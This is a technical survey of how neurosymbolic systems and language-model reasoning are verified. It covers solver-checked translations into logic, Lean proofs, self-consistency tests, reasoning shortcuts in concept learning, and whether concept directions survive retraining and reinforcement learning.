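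Acar and Goldweber's method uses a solver to order candidate formulas by strictness. It starts with a strict formula and moves to a looser one only if a language model confirms that the additional cases it allows still meet the requirement. If the model wrongly refuses, the final formula is stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce. Only a wrong confirmation can let a violation through. On 20 cloud-security requirements judged by experts, the method chose no unsafe formulas, while a majority vote chose five. On a further 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

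FOL-Proof uses a hand-written grammar of English to check a language model's translation of a sentence into logic. The grammar produces the sentence's possible readings, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every student read a book" may mean that each student read some book or that all of them read the same one. FOL-Proof accepts either reading, so it can certify one that the writer did not intend. If the grammar cannot handle a sentence, the system abstains. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations in reasoning tests, every answer it let through was correct.

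### Proofs written in Lean

A theorem in Lean is already a formal statement, so there is no English argument to translate. Lean's kernel, its trusted core, checks every step, so the proof is equally certain whether a mathematician, a language model or a blind search produced it. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a sound kernel certifies every step it accepts, whereas a neural judge gives only a probability.

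A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is manageable for a single theorem, but Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical for law, where their formulas used a vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates.

Lean can also prove theorems about translation methods, but the theorems depend on assumptions about the language model. Acar and Goldweber used Lean to check that their method chooses only safe formulas if the language model never confirms a false step. The three unsafe choices are consistent with this theorem and show that the model did confirm false steps.

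### Systems that check less than the whole answer

Some systems use formal rules without proving that the answer obeys them. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) translates accounting rules into logic and puts them in a model's prompt as guidance. Although the V in VERAFI stands for "verified", no solver checks the answer afterwards. In tests, the rules raised accuracy on financial questions by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%.

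*Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what it guarantees. Forethought divides an agent's task into small steps, such as finding a file and choosing a search function. Ordinary code performs some steps, and small language models perform the rest. Each step has a contract, a condition that its output must satisfy.

The code can guarantee that the agent never calls a function with a parameter missing, but not that the agent chose the right function. Similarly, a contract may require every extracted name to appear in the user's request. This catches an invented file name, but not a wrong choice between two files the user mentioned.

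Bhat and colleagues define verification as contract checking plus testing, which they say does not prove end-to-end correctness. The contracts are still useful. When the researchers removed the contracts along with the code that handles failures, most of the improvement in accuracy disappeared.

### Does the model itself respect the axioms?

All of these methods examine one piece of text at a time. A model could write a valid argument in one conversation that Charlie qualifies for benefits, and another in a different conversation that he does not, using a different common-sense premise. VeriCoT could pass both arguments because it never compares them.

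To find such contradictions, researchers can ask related questions and compare the answers with a rule of logic:

- **Negation:** a model that answers "yes" to a statement should answer "no" to its negation.
- **Transitivity:** if it puts A before B and B before C, it should put A before C.
- **Equivalent wording:** it should give the same answer when the question changes only in phrasing.

The tests don't require anyone to know the right answers, since a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong. They measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that gets every question wrong passes both the negation and transitivity tests. If a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will contradict itself on 9.5% of negation pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and on 4.75% of transitivity tests.

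The Texas experiment includes something close to a test of equivalent wording. Each model translated a rule into logic, put the formula back into English, and then translated its own English into logic again. Before any repairs, these are the shares of rules for which the two formulas were equivalent:

| Model | 150 traffic rules | 77 wildlife rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 62.3% |
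| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 66.2% |

These figures show that a model often fails to preserve a rule's logical meaning through its own rewording. They do not isolate how consistently a model interprets equivalent sentences, because some mismatches arose when the English version lost part of the rule.

Even a model with perfect scores would have been tested on only a sample of questions. A model that is consistent on short prompts may also become inconsistent over a long conversation, during which its internal concepts can change.

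### Does the written reasoning reflect the computation?

A valid chain of thought does not show how the model reached its answer. The network computes each new word from the text so far, so the written steps can influence the conclusion. But the network may also favour an answer from the start and produce steps that fit it. The solver cannot distinguish these cases because it receives the same text in both.

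Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a written step by editing that step and letting the model continue. If they change Charlie's birth year in the chain to 1990 and the model still concludes that he qualifies, its answer did not depend on that step. The answer may have come from the original question, or from something the model never wrote down.

In a different experiment, Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors that VeriCoT had found, together with the judge's assessment of the premises, and asked it to revise its reasoning.

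| Dataset | Chains that passed, before → after | Right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.6% | 75.8% → 73.7% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% → 23.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 36.9% | 81.4% → 80.5% |

Many more chains passed, but the answers were no better overall. On ProofWriter, the share of passing chains with right answers fell from 94.1% to 90.4%, so passing became a weaker sign of a right answer.

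One explanation is that the model can improve its written argument without changing whatever produced the answer. Another is that the original reasoning was often sound but poorly worded for translation, and the revision only made it easier to check. The experiment cannot distinguish between them because it compares texts and answers, not the computations inside the network.

If the premises are true and the translation into logic is faithful, a valid argument establishes its conclusion even if the model reached it in some other way. Someone who needs only that conclusion may therefore not need to know how the model reached it. But someone who wants to predict how the model will answer other questions needs to know what the network computed, and a proof about the text does not show that.

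## Does obeying the rules show that the concepts mean what the rules say?

A car whose network reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should, because its rules require a stop for both. Suppose the manufacturer installs the same network in an ambulance and adds an exception that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road. If someone steps into the street during an emergency, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the exception applies and the ambulance drives on.

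Marconato and colleagues use this case to show how a reasoning shortcut can cause harm. The ambulance never breaks its rules, because the rules refer to the network's outputs and not to the street. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Rules relate symbols only to other symbols, so something else has to connect the symbols to the world. In a hybrid system, training has to make that connection, but it usually rewards only the final answer.

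### A formal definition

Let g stand for what is really in a scene, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for it. A trained network turns each g into a report α(g), which may differ from g. The intended network has α(g) = g throughout. A reasoning shortcut is any other α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

For the car, g has four possible values. Only an empty road with no red light allows driving, so the network has to identify that case correctly. The other three cases all require a stop, so for each one the network can output any of the three without changing the action. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, and 26 of them are shortcuts. More data of the same kind does not help, because all 27 give the right action in every possible scene.

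### Four symbols and eight readings

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the question as a puzzle: how many ways of assigning meanings satisfy all the rules? In their first example, a network has to learn to read four symbols, a, b, c and d, which stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data supply only two facts:

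a + d = 3 and b + c = 3.

If each symbol must have a different value, a can take any of the four values, and this fixes d. The two values left over go to b and c in either order. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid readings:

| a | b | c | d | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
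| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |

Suppose someone labels b as 1. Then c must be 2, which leaves 0 and 3 for a and d, so only two rows of the table remain, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). Takemura and colleagues write in their introduction that the eight readings fall to four, but in an appendix they work through the same step and correctly find two. Four would be right if symbols could share a value, because b = 1 would still force c = 2, but a could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with d = 3 − a.

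Labelling the symbol a as well leaves only the intended reading in either case. Labelling just one symbol cannot guarantee this, whichever symbol is chosen. The label has four possible values, so it divides the eight readings into at most four groups, and at least one group contains more than one reading.

### Swaps and rotations

One way to look for shortcuts is to swap two values and see whether the rules still hold. In the example, swapping 1 and 2 in the intended reading gives (0, 2, 1, 3), which is also valid. If a rule set has only one valid one-to-one reading, every such swap must break a rule, or it would produce a second valid reading.

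A system can obey the rules even if its concepts don't have their intended meanings. Takemura and colleagues show this with three symbols, a, b and c, that stand for 0, 1 and 2. The rules say that b comes one step after a and c one step after b, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy both rules because they shift all three values by the same number of steps. Swapping just two values always breaks a rule. For example, swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), where b no longer comes one step after a.

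These rules link all three symbols, whereas the two sums in the four-symbol example share no symbol. So linking every symbol to the others does not guarantee a unique reading either. Takemura and colleagues leave open which easily checked conditions would guarantee one.

### The cost of deciding

Someone can show that a rule set allows a shortcut by presenting a second reading, which a computer can quickly check against the rules. Nobody knows a comparably short way to show that no second reading exists. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the intended reading is unique is coNP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof.

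The proof turns any propositional formula into a rule set. Each variable becomes a pair of symbols that can take two values in either order, with one order meaning "true" and the other "false". A reading therefore assigns true or false to every variable. The rules permit the intended reading and any other reading whose assignment satisfies the formula. An extra variable ensures that the intended reading does not itself satisfy the formula. The intended reading is then the only one the rules permit exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

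The same construction produces one shortcut for each solution of a formula, so counting shortcuts is as hard as counting solutions, which is #P-complete. Choosing the fewest labels that remove every shortcut is NP-hard if one batch of labels can cover several concepts, because the problem then includes set cover, the problem of covering a set with as few given subsets as possible.

### Checking a rule set before training

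Many practical rule sets are much easier than these worst cases. Takemura and colleagues check them with answer-set programming, in which a user states conditions and a solver lists the combinations that satisfy them. The check needs no trained network:

1. State which values each symbol may take, and whether two symbols may share one.
2. Add the rules and the known answers as constraints.
3. Confirm that the intended reading satisfies them.
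4. Exclude the intended reading and search for another.

If the search finds nothing, the intended reading is the only one. If it finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, adds its correct value as a new constraint, and searches again.

They tried this on eight tasks from rsbench, a public collection of tests for reasoning shortcuts. Four use handwritten digits from MNIST, two use scenes of simple objects (Kandinsky and CLE4EVR), and two use driving scenes (BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA). Each search took about half a second at most and stopped at 10,000 shortcuts. The last column shows how many concept values the repair procedure had to add when values could repeat.

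| Task | Concepts | Shortcuts, values may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Values added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

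All eight tasks allow shortcuts if values may repeat, and six still allow them if values may not repeat. The digit tasks need only one or two added values. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure had to supply the correct value of every concept, so the rules did not help determine what the concepts mean.

The two failures are puzzling. Takemura and colleagues connect the failure on SDD-OIA with the NP-hardness of finding the smallest repair, but the procedure does not need the smallest one. Each round fixes a new concept, so 21 of the 100 rounds they allowed should be enough to fix all 21 concepts and leave only the intended reading.

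The counts for the last four tasks should also be read with caution. Takemura and colleagues based them on two to eight made-up examples per task, and a full training set could rule out many of the shortcuts. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out a further problem with the one-to-one column. The driving task has 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, which cannot be matched one-to-one with two values. Takemura and colleagues must have recoded these tasks to fit their definition, but they do not explain how. Xu does not claim that the counts are wrong under that recoding.

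### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

The statement "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and logicians call it vacuously true in that case. A network can therefore satisfy it by never outputting P, without learning anything about Q.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested whether training leads to this. They removed every label for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and supplied a rule in its place: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. They then tested several systems on images of sixes:

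| System | Upside-down sixes not read as 9 | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The network trained with semantic loss never read an upside-down six as a 9, although the two look alike and the network trained without the rule read it that way 67% of the time. The rule held for every six in the test, but the network trained with semantic loss recognised none of them, so the perfect score in the middle column is a sign that something went wrong.

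Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's better result to the way it ties each network output to a single logical statement, but the advantage was not reliable. When they removed the labels for 9 instead and reversed the rule, their method recognised 65.6% of the nines, against 96.2% for DeepStochLog. On a second dataset, of postal digits, no system recognised more than 57% of the sixes.

Rules without an "if" can have trivial solutions too. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes images of three digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two add up to the third. The network can satisfy the rule on every example by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

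Testers can identify the vacuous case by collecting images in which P is present and counting how often the network outputs P. They can use the same check to identify a specification network that never detects a stop sign.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective, and the range of functions the network can learn.

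Whether right answers guarantee right concepts depends on the rule. For example, a network might predict two yes-or-no concepts, C₁ and C₂, written as 1 and 0. If the answer is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so a network with the right answers must have the right concepts. If the answer is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the same answer, so the network can confuse them and still be right.

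Training data can remove ambiguity that the rules leave. In the four-symbol example, a picture of two b's with the answer 2 fixes the meaning of b as a label would, and a picture of two a's with the answer 0 removes the remaining ambiguity. For the same reason, ordinary digit addition has no shortcuts if the training set contains every pair of digits and the network reads each digit separately and in the same way.

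That last condition concerns what the network can learn. Suppose the task is to report whether two binary digits differ. A network that processes both digits together has 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If it instead applies the same reader to each digit separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

The training objective is the easiest source to change, because developers can reward more than the final answer. Several of the remedies below do this.

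Marconato and colleagues prove that if the count of shortcuts is zero, and the reasoning layer meets a technical condition that probabilistic layers satisfy, then any network that fits the training distribution perfectly has the right concepts. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach a perfect fit.

Takemura and Inoue ran an experiment on MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and the four sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three ways of reading the digits fit these sums. One is correct, and the other two are shortcuts that read 0 and 1 correctly but get 2, 3 and 4 wrong. Two of the systems tested, NeurASP and Takemura and Inoue's own, read 41.1% of the test digits correctly. That is almost exactly the share of zeros and ones among those digits, so both systems apparently learned a shortcut in every run.

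Takemura and Inoue then added the sum 0 + 2 = 2, which leaves only the intended reading. Their own method rose to 68.3%. NeurASP reached 97.4% when its program listed every permitted pair of digits, but stayed at 41.1% when the program expressed the same rules more compactly. Logic tensor networks scored 19.1% before and after, the score a network would get by reading every image as 0. That reading gives wrong sums, so it is a training failure rather than a reasoning shortcut.

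### Finding shortcuts

The rsbench collection includes a program called countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts before training. It represents each possible α as a table of zeros and ones, writes the conditions for a shortcut as a logical formula, and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The answer-set check by Takemura and colleagues complements countrss by establishing whether there are any shortcuts at all.

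After training, the best test is to compare the concepts the network assigns to images with the images' labels. Even with labels, some summary measures miss shortcuts. Concept collapse, for example, measures how far a network merges different concepts into one. A network that swaps 0 and 1 merges nothing, so it gets a perfect score.

Without concept labels, testers can train several networks to high accuracy and compare their concepts. If two networks disagree about the concepts in an image, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

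Xu looked for shortcuts in networks trained on the digit-arithmetic tasks in rsbench, with ten runs per task. In 94 cases, a network misread the digits and still gave the right answer. All 94 involved products equal to 0, where one digit is 0 and the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, every such error occurred in products involving 7 instead. Many of the 94 were probably ordinary misreadings that happened not to affect the answer, since independent mistakes at the networks' error rates would produce 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed.

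### How far the remedies go

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but it may take many labels. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still confuse the unlabelled ones, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. In the results that Marconato and colleagues collected, concept labels prevented all shortcuts on the digit and simple-object tasks but not on BDD-OIA. A large pretrained model could supply labels cheaply but would add its own errors.

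Extra background knowledge can help without labels. If the rules also forbid a light from being red and green at once, the network can no longer predict a red light when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green one, as long as such scenes occur in the training data. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses knowledge about how concepts relate as a preference during training instead of a strict rule. Some tasks don't allow extra rules. For example, adding a rule to arithmetic would change what it means.

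Training on several tasks at once also reduces the number of possible readings. Suppose the training data contain only the digit pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). Their sums, 9 and 5, allow 10 × 6 = 60 readings. Training on the products as well, 20 and 6, leaves four readings, because a network can still swap 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both without changing any sum or product. Marconato and colleagues incorrectly write that only the intended reading remains at this point. A third task, reporting whether the left digit is larger, rules out both swaps and leaves one reading.

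Another option is to require the network to rebuild the image from its concepts. If it reads two different digits as the same value, the concepts don't determine which digit to draw. In the four-symbol example, 16 readings are valid if symbols may share a value, and this requirement removes the eight in which they do. Reconstruction cannot distinguish between the other eight, which are listed in the table above. The method also works better for digits than for street scenes, because rebuilding a whole dashcam image from a few concepts is very hard.

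Prototype methods need only one or a few labelled examples of each concept. The network assigns a new image to the concept whose examples the image most resembles in the network's internal representation. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) used one labelled image per concept. Accuracy on individual digits was 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% on small sudoku boards, compared with 27% and 32% for a method that had no such examples. An earlier prototype method with the same labels did about as well, so the labelled images probably account for most of the gain. The paper's own contribution is a training objective that developers do not have to redesign for each task.

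Prototypes work if the network represents images of the same concept close together, as it readily does with handwritten digits. According to Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor full concept labels prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

### Why the independence assumption hides the ambiguity

When several readings fit equally well, a network's output could at least reflect this uncertainty. Most hybrid systems can't represent it properly because they treat the concepts in an image as independent and multiply their probabilities.

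Marconato and colleagues explain the problem with the task of reporting whether two binary digits differ. Suppose the image shows 1 and 0. The intended reading is (1, 0), and the shortcut that swaps the digits gives (0, 1). Nothing in the training data favours either, so the network should give each a probability of one half:

| Reading | Answer | Appropriate uncertainty | Independent, 50% per digit |
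|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | different | 50% | 25% |
| (0, 1) | different | 50% | 25% |
| (0, 0) | same | 0% | 25% |
| (1, 1) | same | 0% | 25% |

A network that treats the digits as independent can give each digit a 50% chance of being 1, but multiplying these probabilities gives each of the four readings 25%, so half of the total goes to the wrong answer, "same". Training penalises this, and the network can avoid the penalty by becoming certain of one reading. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the general result, in which the model settles on one of the candidates without evidence favouring it.

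A 99% confidence in "red light" may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice that training reinforced. The confidence shows that this interpretation fits the answers, but the swapped interpretation would fit them equally well.

BEARS works around this by training an ensemble, typically of five to ten networks, and rewarding them for finding different readings. Each network still treats the concepts as independent, but the average of their predictions can represent dependence between concepts. If half the networks predict (1, 0) with certainty and half predict (0, 1), the average exactly matches the appropriate uncertainty in the table. For the car, the networks' outputs would differ on pedestrians and red lights but match on green lights, so users would learn which reports to distrust. NeSyDM gets a similar result from a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, using the earlier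 ones to predict the later ones.

Neither method removes a shortcut, but both can reduce the labelling needed, because developers can ask for labels on the concepts with the most uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than choosing which concepts to label by an ordinary hybrid system's confidence, which is often uninformative.

### Proofs about a misnamed concept

A theorem that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians covers only the network output named "pedestrian". In the ambulance, that output never activates for a person in the road. The formula "if pedestrian, then stop" can therefore be true for every possible image, and its certificate can pass an independent check, even though the ambulance drives at people during emergencies.

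Stronger verification of the same kind would not help. A robustness proof would guarantee that this network keeps classifying a pedestrian as a "red light" when the picture gets slightly brighter. Marra and colleagues state that a guarantee is useful only if the specification captures what the user wants and the model's computations are consistent with the intended meaning of its symbols.

Some specifications avoid the problem because they contain no learned concepts. The crosswind car's rule refers to positions in metres and changes in velocity, which engineers can measure directly.

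Marconato and colleagues also point out that shortcuts do no harm if people need only correct answers on familiar inputs. For example, confusing pedestrians with red lights does no harm in a car that only performs its original task, but it matters when someone reuses either concept in a new rule, an explanation, a proof or further training.

The uniqueness check is the only way logic provides evidence about what the concepts mean. If the rules and the data allow only the intended reading, correct answers are also evidence that the concepts have their intended meanings. But the check requires a list of the concept combinations that occur in the training data. For sums of digits, the designers have that list because they assembled the data themselves, whereas for dashcam videos, someone has to watch the footage and write down where the pedestrians are.

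## Do a system's concepts keep their meaning over time?

Suppose tests on labelled images confirm that a car's "red light" concept responds only to red lights. The manufacturer then retrains the network on footage from another city. The rules still refer to the network's "red light" output, but the tests were run on the old weights, so the output may now respond to other things. A language model's concepts may shift even without retraining, because each message in a conversation changes the activations where researchers look for them.

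### Information, direction and use

A hybrid system has a separate output for each concept, but in a language model researchers have to find concepts in the activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They collect texts with and without a concept and train a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define a concept direction in activation space, and the position of the activations along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present.

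After an update, any of these may have survived:

- **The information:** a newly trained probe can still detect the concept.
- **The direction:** the old probe still works.
- **The use:** the network still relies on the concept in the same way to compute its output.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, draws nearly the same distinction and tests the first two on a language model.

Each needs its own measurement. To measure the information, researchers train a new probe and test it on fresh examples. They often score it by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To compare directions, they compute the cosine of the angle between the old and new ones, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They can also run the old probe on the new network, a test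 called transfer. To measure the use, they have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

A small example shows why the cosine can't replace the transfer test. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if there is a red light and −1 if there isn't, and the second is unrelated to the light and varies evenly between −2 and 2. The old probe reads the first number. Retraining then rotates all activations by 60 degrees. A new probe along the rotated direction is still perfect, and its cosine with the old one is 0.5. The old probe now computes

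0.5 × (first number) − 0.87 × (second number),

which gives the wrong answer 36% of the time. But if the second number were always 0, the old probe would never be wrong, although the cosine would still be 0.5.

The rotation also leaves the network's outputs unchanged if retraining rotates the next layer's weights to match.

Information that a probe can read may have no effect on the output. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven language models into components, rebuilt the activations from a subset of those components, and ran the rest of the model on the result. They kept 73% of the components when selecting them to reproduce the activations, but 6.6% when selecting them to preserve only the model's predictions, with a 0.8 percentage point drop in accuracy. They repeated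 this at eight stages of training, but most of the components have no human name, so the results don't show whether a model kept using any particular concept.

### Learning one task after another

Researchers on hybrid systems encountered this problem early. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) trained hybrids on a sequence of tasks without keeping all the old data. Networks trained this way tend to lose earlier skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The rules and data could differ between tasks, but the concepts were supposed to keep their meaning.

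One sequence had nine tasks, all about adding two handwritten digits. The first contained only pairs that add up to 0 or 1, the next only pairs that add up to 2 or 3, and the last only pairs that add up to 16 or 17. By then, the network saw only the digits 7, 8 and 9. These are the results on all nine tasks after the last one, for DeepProbLog, a hybrid that computes the probability of each sum from the probabilities of the digits:

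| Training method | Sums right | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Replaying stored examples | 44.3% | 62.0% |
| Replaying stored examples with the old network's answers | 68.3% | 81.3% |
| COOL | 71.9% | 84.5% |

When trained on all the tasks at once, the same system got about 96% of the sums right.

Marconato and colleagues propose COOL (concept-level continual learning) as a remedy. It saves the earlier network's concept probabilities with each stored example and penalises the new network for departing from them. On this sequence, its lead over the second-best method is small relative to the variation in that method's score, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across runs. The sequence was designed to have no reasoning shortcuts, so right answers were enough to fix the meaning of each digit.

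The same experiment shows an advantage of explicit rules. Marconato and colleagues also tested a network that reads digits but has to learn how to add them. With COOL, it read 78.1% of the digits correctly but got only 38.0% of the sums right. If its reading errors were independent, it would have read both digits correctly about 61% of the time, so it must have forgotten some of its addition. DeepProbLog can't forget how to add because its rules of addition are not learned. By the same calculation, it would have read both digits correctly about 71% of the time, which is almost the same as its score on sums.

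### When new tasks change old concepts

The results change when the rules allow shortcuts. In another test, a hybrid must report whether two objects have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks uses two new colours and two new shapes.

Suppose the first task has grey and red objects and the second has green and blue ones. The network learns "grey" and "red" correctly. It can then answer every question in the second task correctly by labelling green objects "grey" and blue ones "red", since it only has to tell the two colours apart. It still compares grey with red objects correctly, so replaying old examples doesn't expose the change. But "grey" now means "grey or green", and the network will report that a grey object and a green one have the same colour.

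A further test uses even digits in its first task and odd digits in its second. The first task has only four sums: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. If the network reads each digit the same way everywhere, six readings fit these sums. In one of them, the network reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. If it then learns the odd digits correctly in the second task, it gets all the sums in both tasks right but cannot tell a 0 from a 5.

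Concept labels alone did not prevent this. Even with labels, the second-best method from the table learned good concepts for one task but corrupted them while training on the next. Its concept accuracy across all tasks was about 20% to 50%. COOL's was higher by about 30 percentage points on the digits and 60 on the coloured objects, with similar or larger gains on new combinations of familiar objects. COOL needed labels for only 1% of the training examples, about 30 per task for the digits and 12 for the objects.

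Marconato and colleagues also prove a theorem about stability. In simplified form, it states that

new loss on old tasks ≤ old loss on old tasks + γ × (total change in the concept probabilities on the old examples),

where γ is a finite constant. The reasoning behind such a bound is short. As in Chen and Zhao's argument about attacks on images, the answer's probability can't change by more than the concept probabilities do in total. The loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, so it changes by at most 1/q times as much, where q is the lowest probability that either network gives to a right answer.

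The bound is useful only when q is large enough. With q = 0.5, a total change of 0.1 in an example's concept probabilities adds at most 0.2 to its loss. With q = 0.001, the bound allows the same change to add up to 100, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem also covers only the old training examples, most of which the developers no longer have. It limits errors in the answers rather than in the concepts, so a network that has always confused pedestrians with red lights still satisfies it if it continues to confuse them.

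### Does reinforcement learning move concept directions?

Developers train most language models further after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Two 2026 studies measured how much this training changes a model's concepts, and their results differ greatly.

Nabi compared two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. One version had been trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem and favours the better ones. In each of the 28 layers, Nabi subtracted the average activation for the factual questions from the average for the mathematics problems to get a direction that separates the two groups.

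In the best layer, this direction separated the groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), and a new probe did just as well after GRPO. But the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.453 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.173 in the middle of the network. The old and new directions were still related, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

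Nabi didn't run the old probe on the new model, so the study doesn't show whether the old probe would have failed. The perfect decoding is also less impressive because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model, was right 96% of the time. Any language model that distinguishes words could pass this test before and after training.

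In the other study, *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) described each concept by a region of activation space. Its axis is the average direction of the examples that show the concept, and it has limits on how far examples may lie from that axis and how long their vectors may be. Tang and colleagues measured how far each axis moved in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine).

Training Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text, to answer questions about pictures moved the axes of its visual concepts by 0.018 to 0.033 in the final layer and hardly at all in earlier layers. For comparison, two axes computed from separate sets of 50 examples of the same visual concept differ by 0.014 on average across the models tested. Training a text model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics with GRPO, which is a closer match to Nabi's study, moved the axes even less.

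| Training | What moved | Cosine distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi, GRPO | Difference between two groups, average over layers | 0.547 | 63° |
| Nabi, GRPO | Whole activations, average over layers | 0.241 | 41° |
| Tang and colleagues, pictures | Concept axes, final layer | 0.018–0.033 | 11–15° |
| Tang and colleagues, GRPO | Concept axes, average in every layer | below 0.000007 | below 0.3° |

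### What explains the difference?

The average direction of examples with a concept can stay almost the same during training even when the difference between those examples and examples without the concept changes completely. This can happen when all activations share a large component, as they often do in language models. Suppose that examples with the concept average (10, 1, 0) and examples without it average (10, −1, 0), and that after training these averages are (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The difference between the groups has turned by 90 degrees, from the second coordinate to the third, but the average direction of the examples with the concept has moved by a cosine distance of only 0.01.

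This can't be the whole explanation, because Nabi also compared whole activations, which include any shared component. These activations moved by 0.241 on average and 0.511 in the final layer. Averaging over many examples can hide some movement in individual ones, but a gap of more than four orders of magnitude must have another cause.

One candidate is the choice of starting model. Nabi's study used someone else's GRPO version, and Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* lists its parent as "Qwen3-0.6B". Qwen, the team that makes the models, lists pretraining as the only training stage for a separate release, "Qwen3-0.6B-Base", while ModuleLLM Tutorial's *Qwen3-0.6B* lists both pretraining and post-training for "Qwen3-0.6B". Nabi calls the starting point the "base model" without specifying which release.

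If Nabi compared against the Base release, the measured change includes all of Qwen's own post-training as well as the GRPO run, so the cosine of 0.453 doesn't show what GRPO did. But Nabi may have used the right parent, the post-trained release. Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, which describes another model apparently from the same project, calls the post-trained release the "base model".

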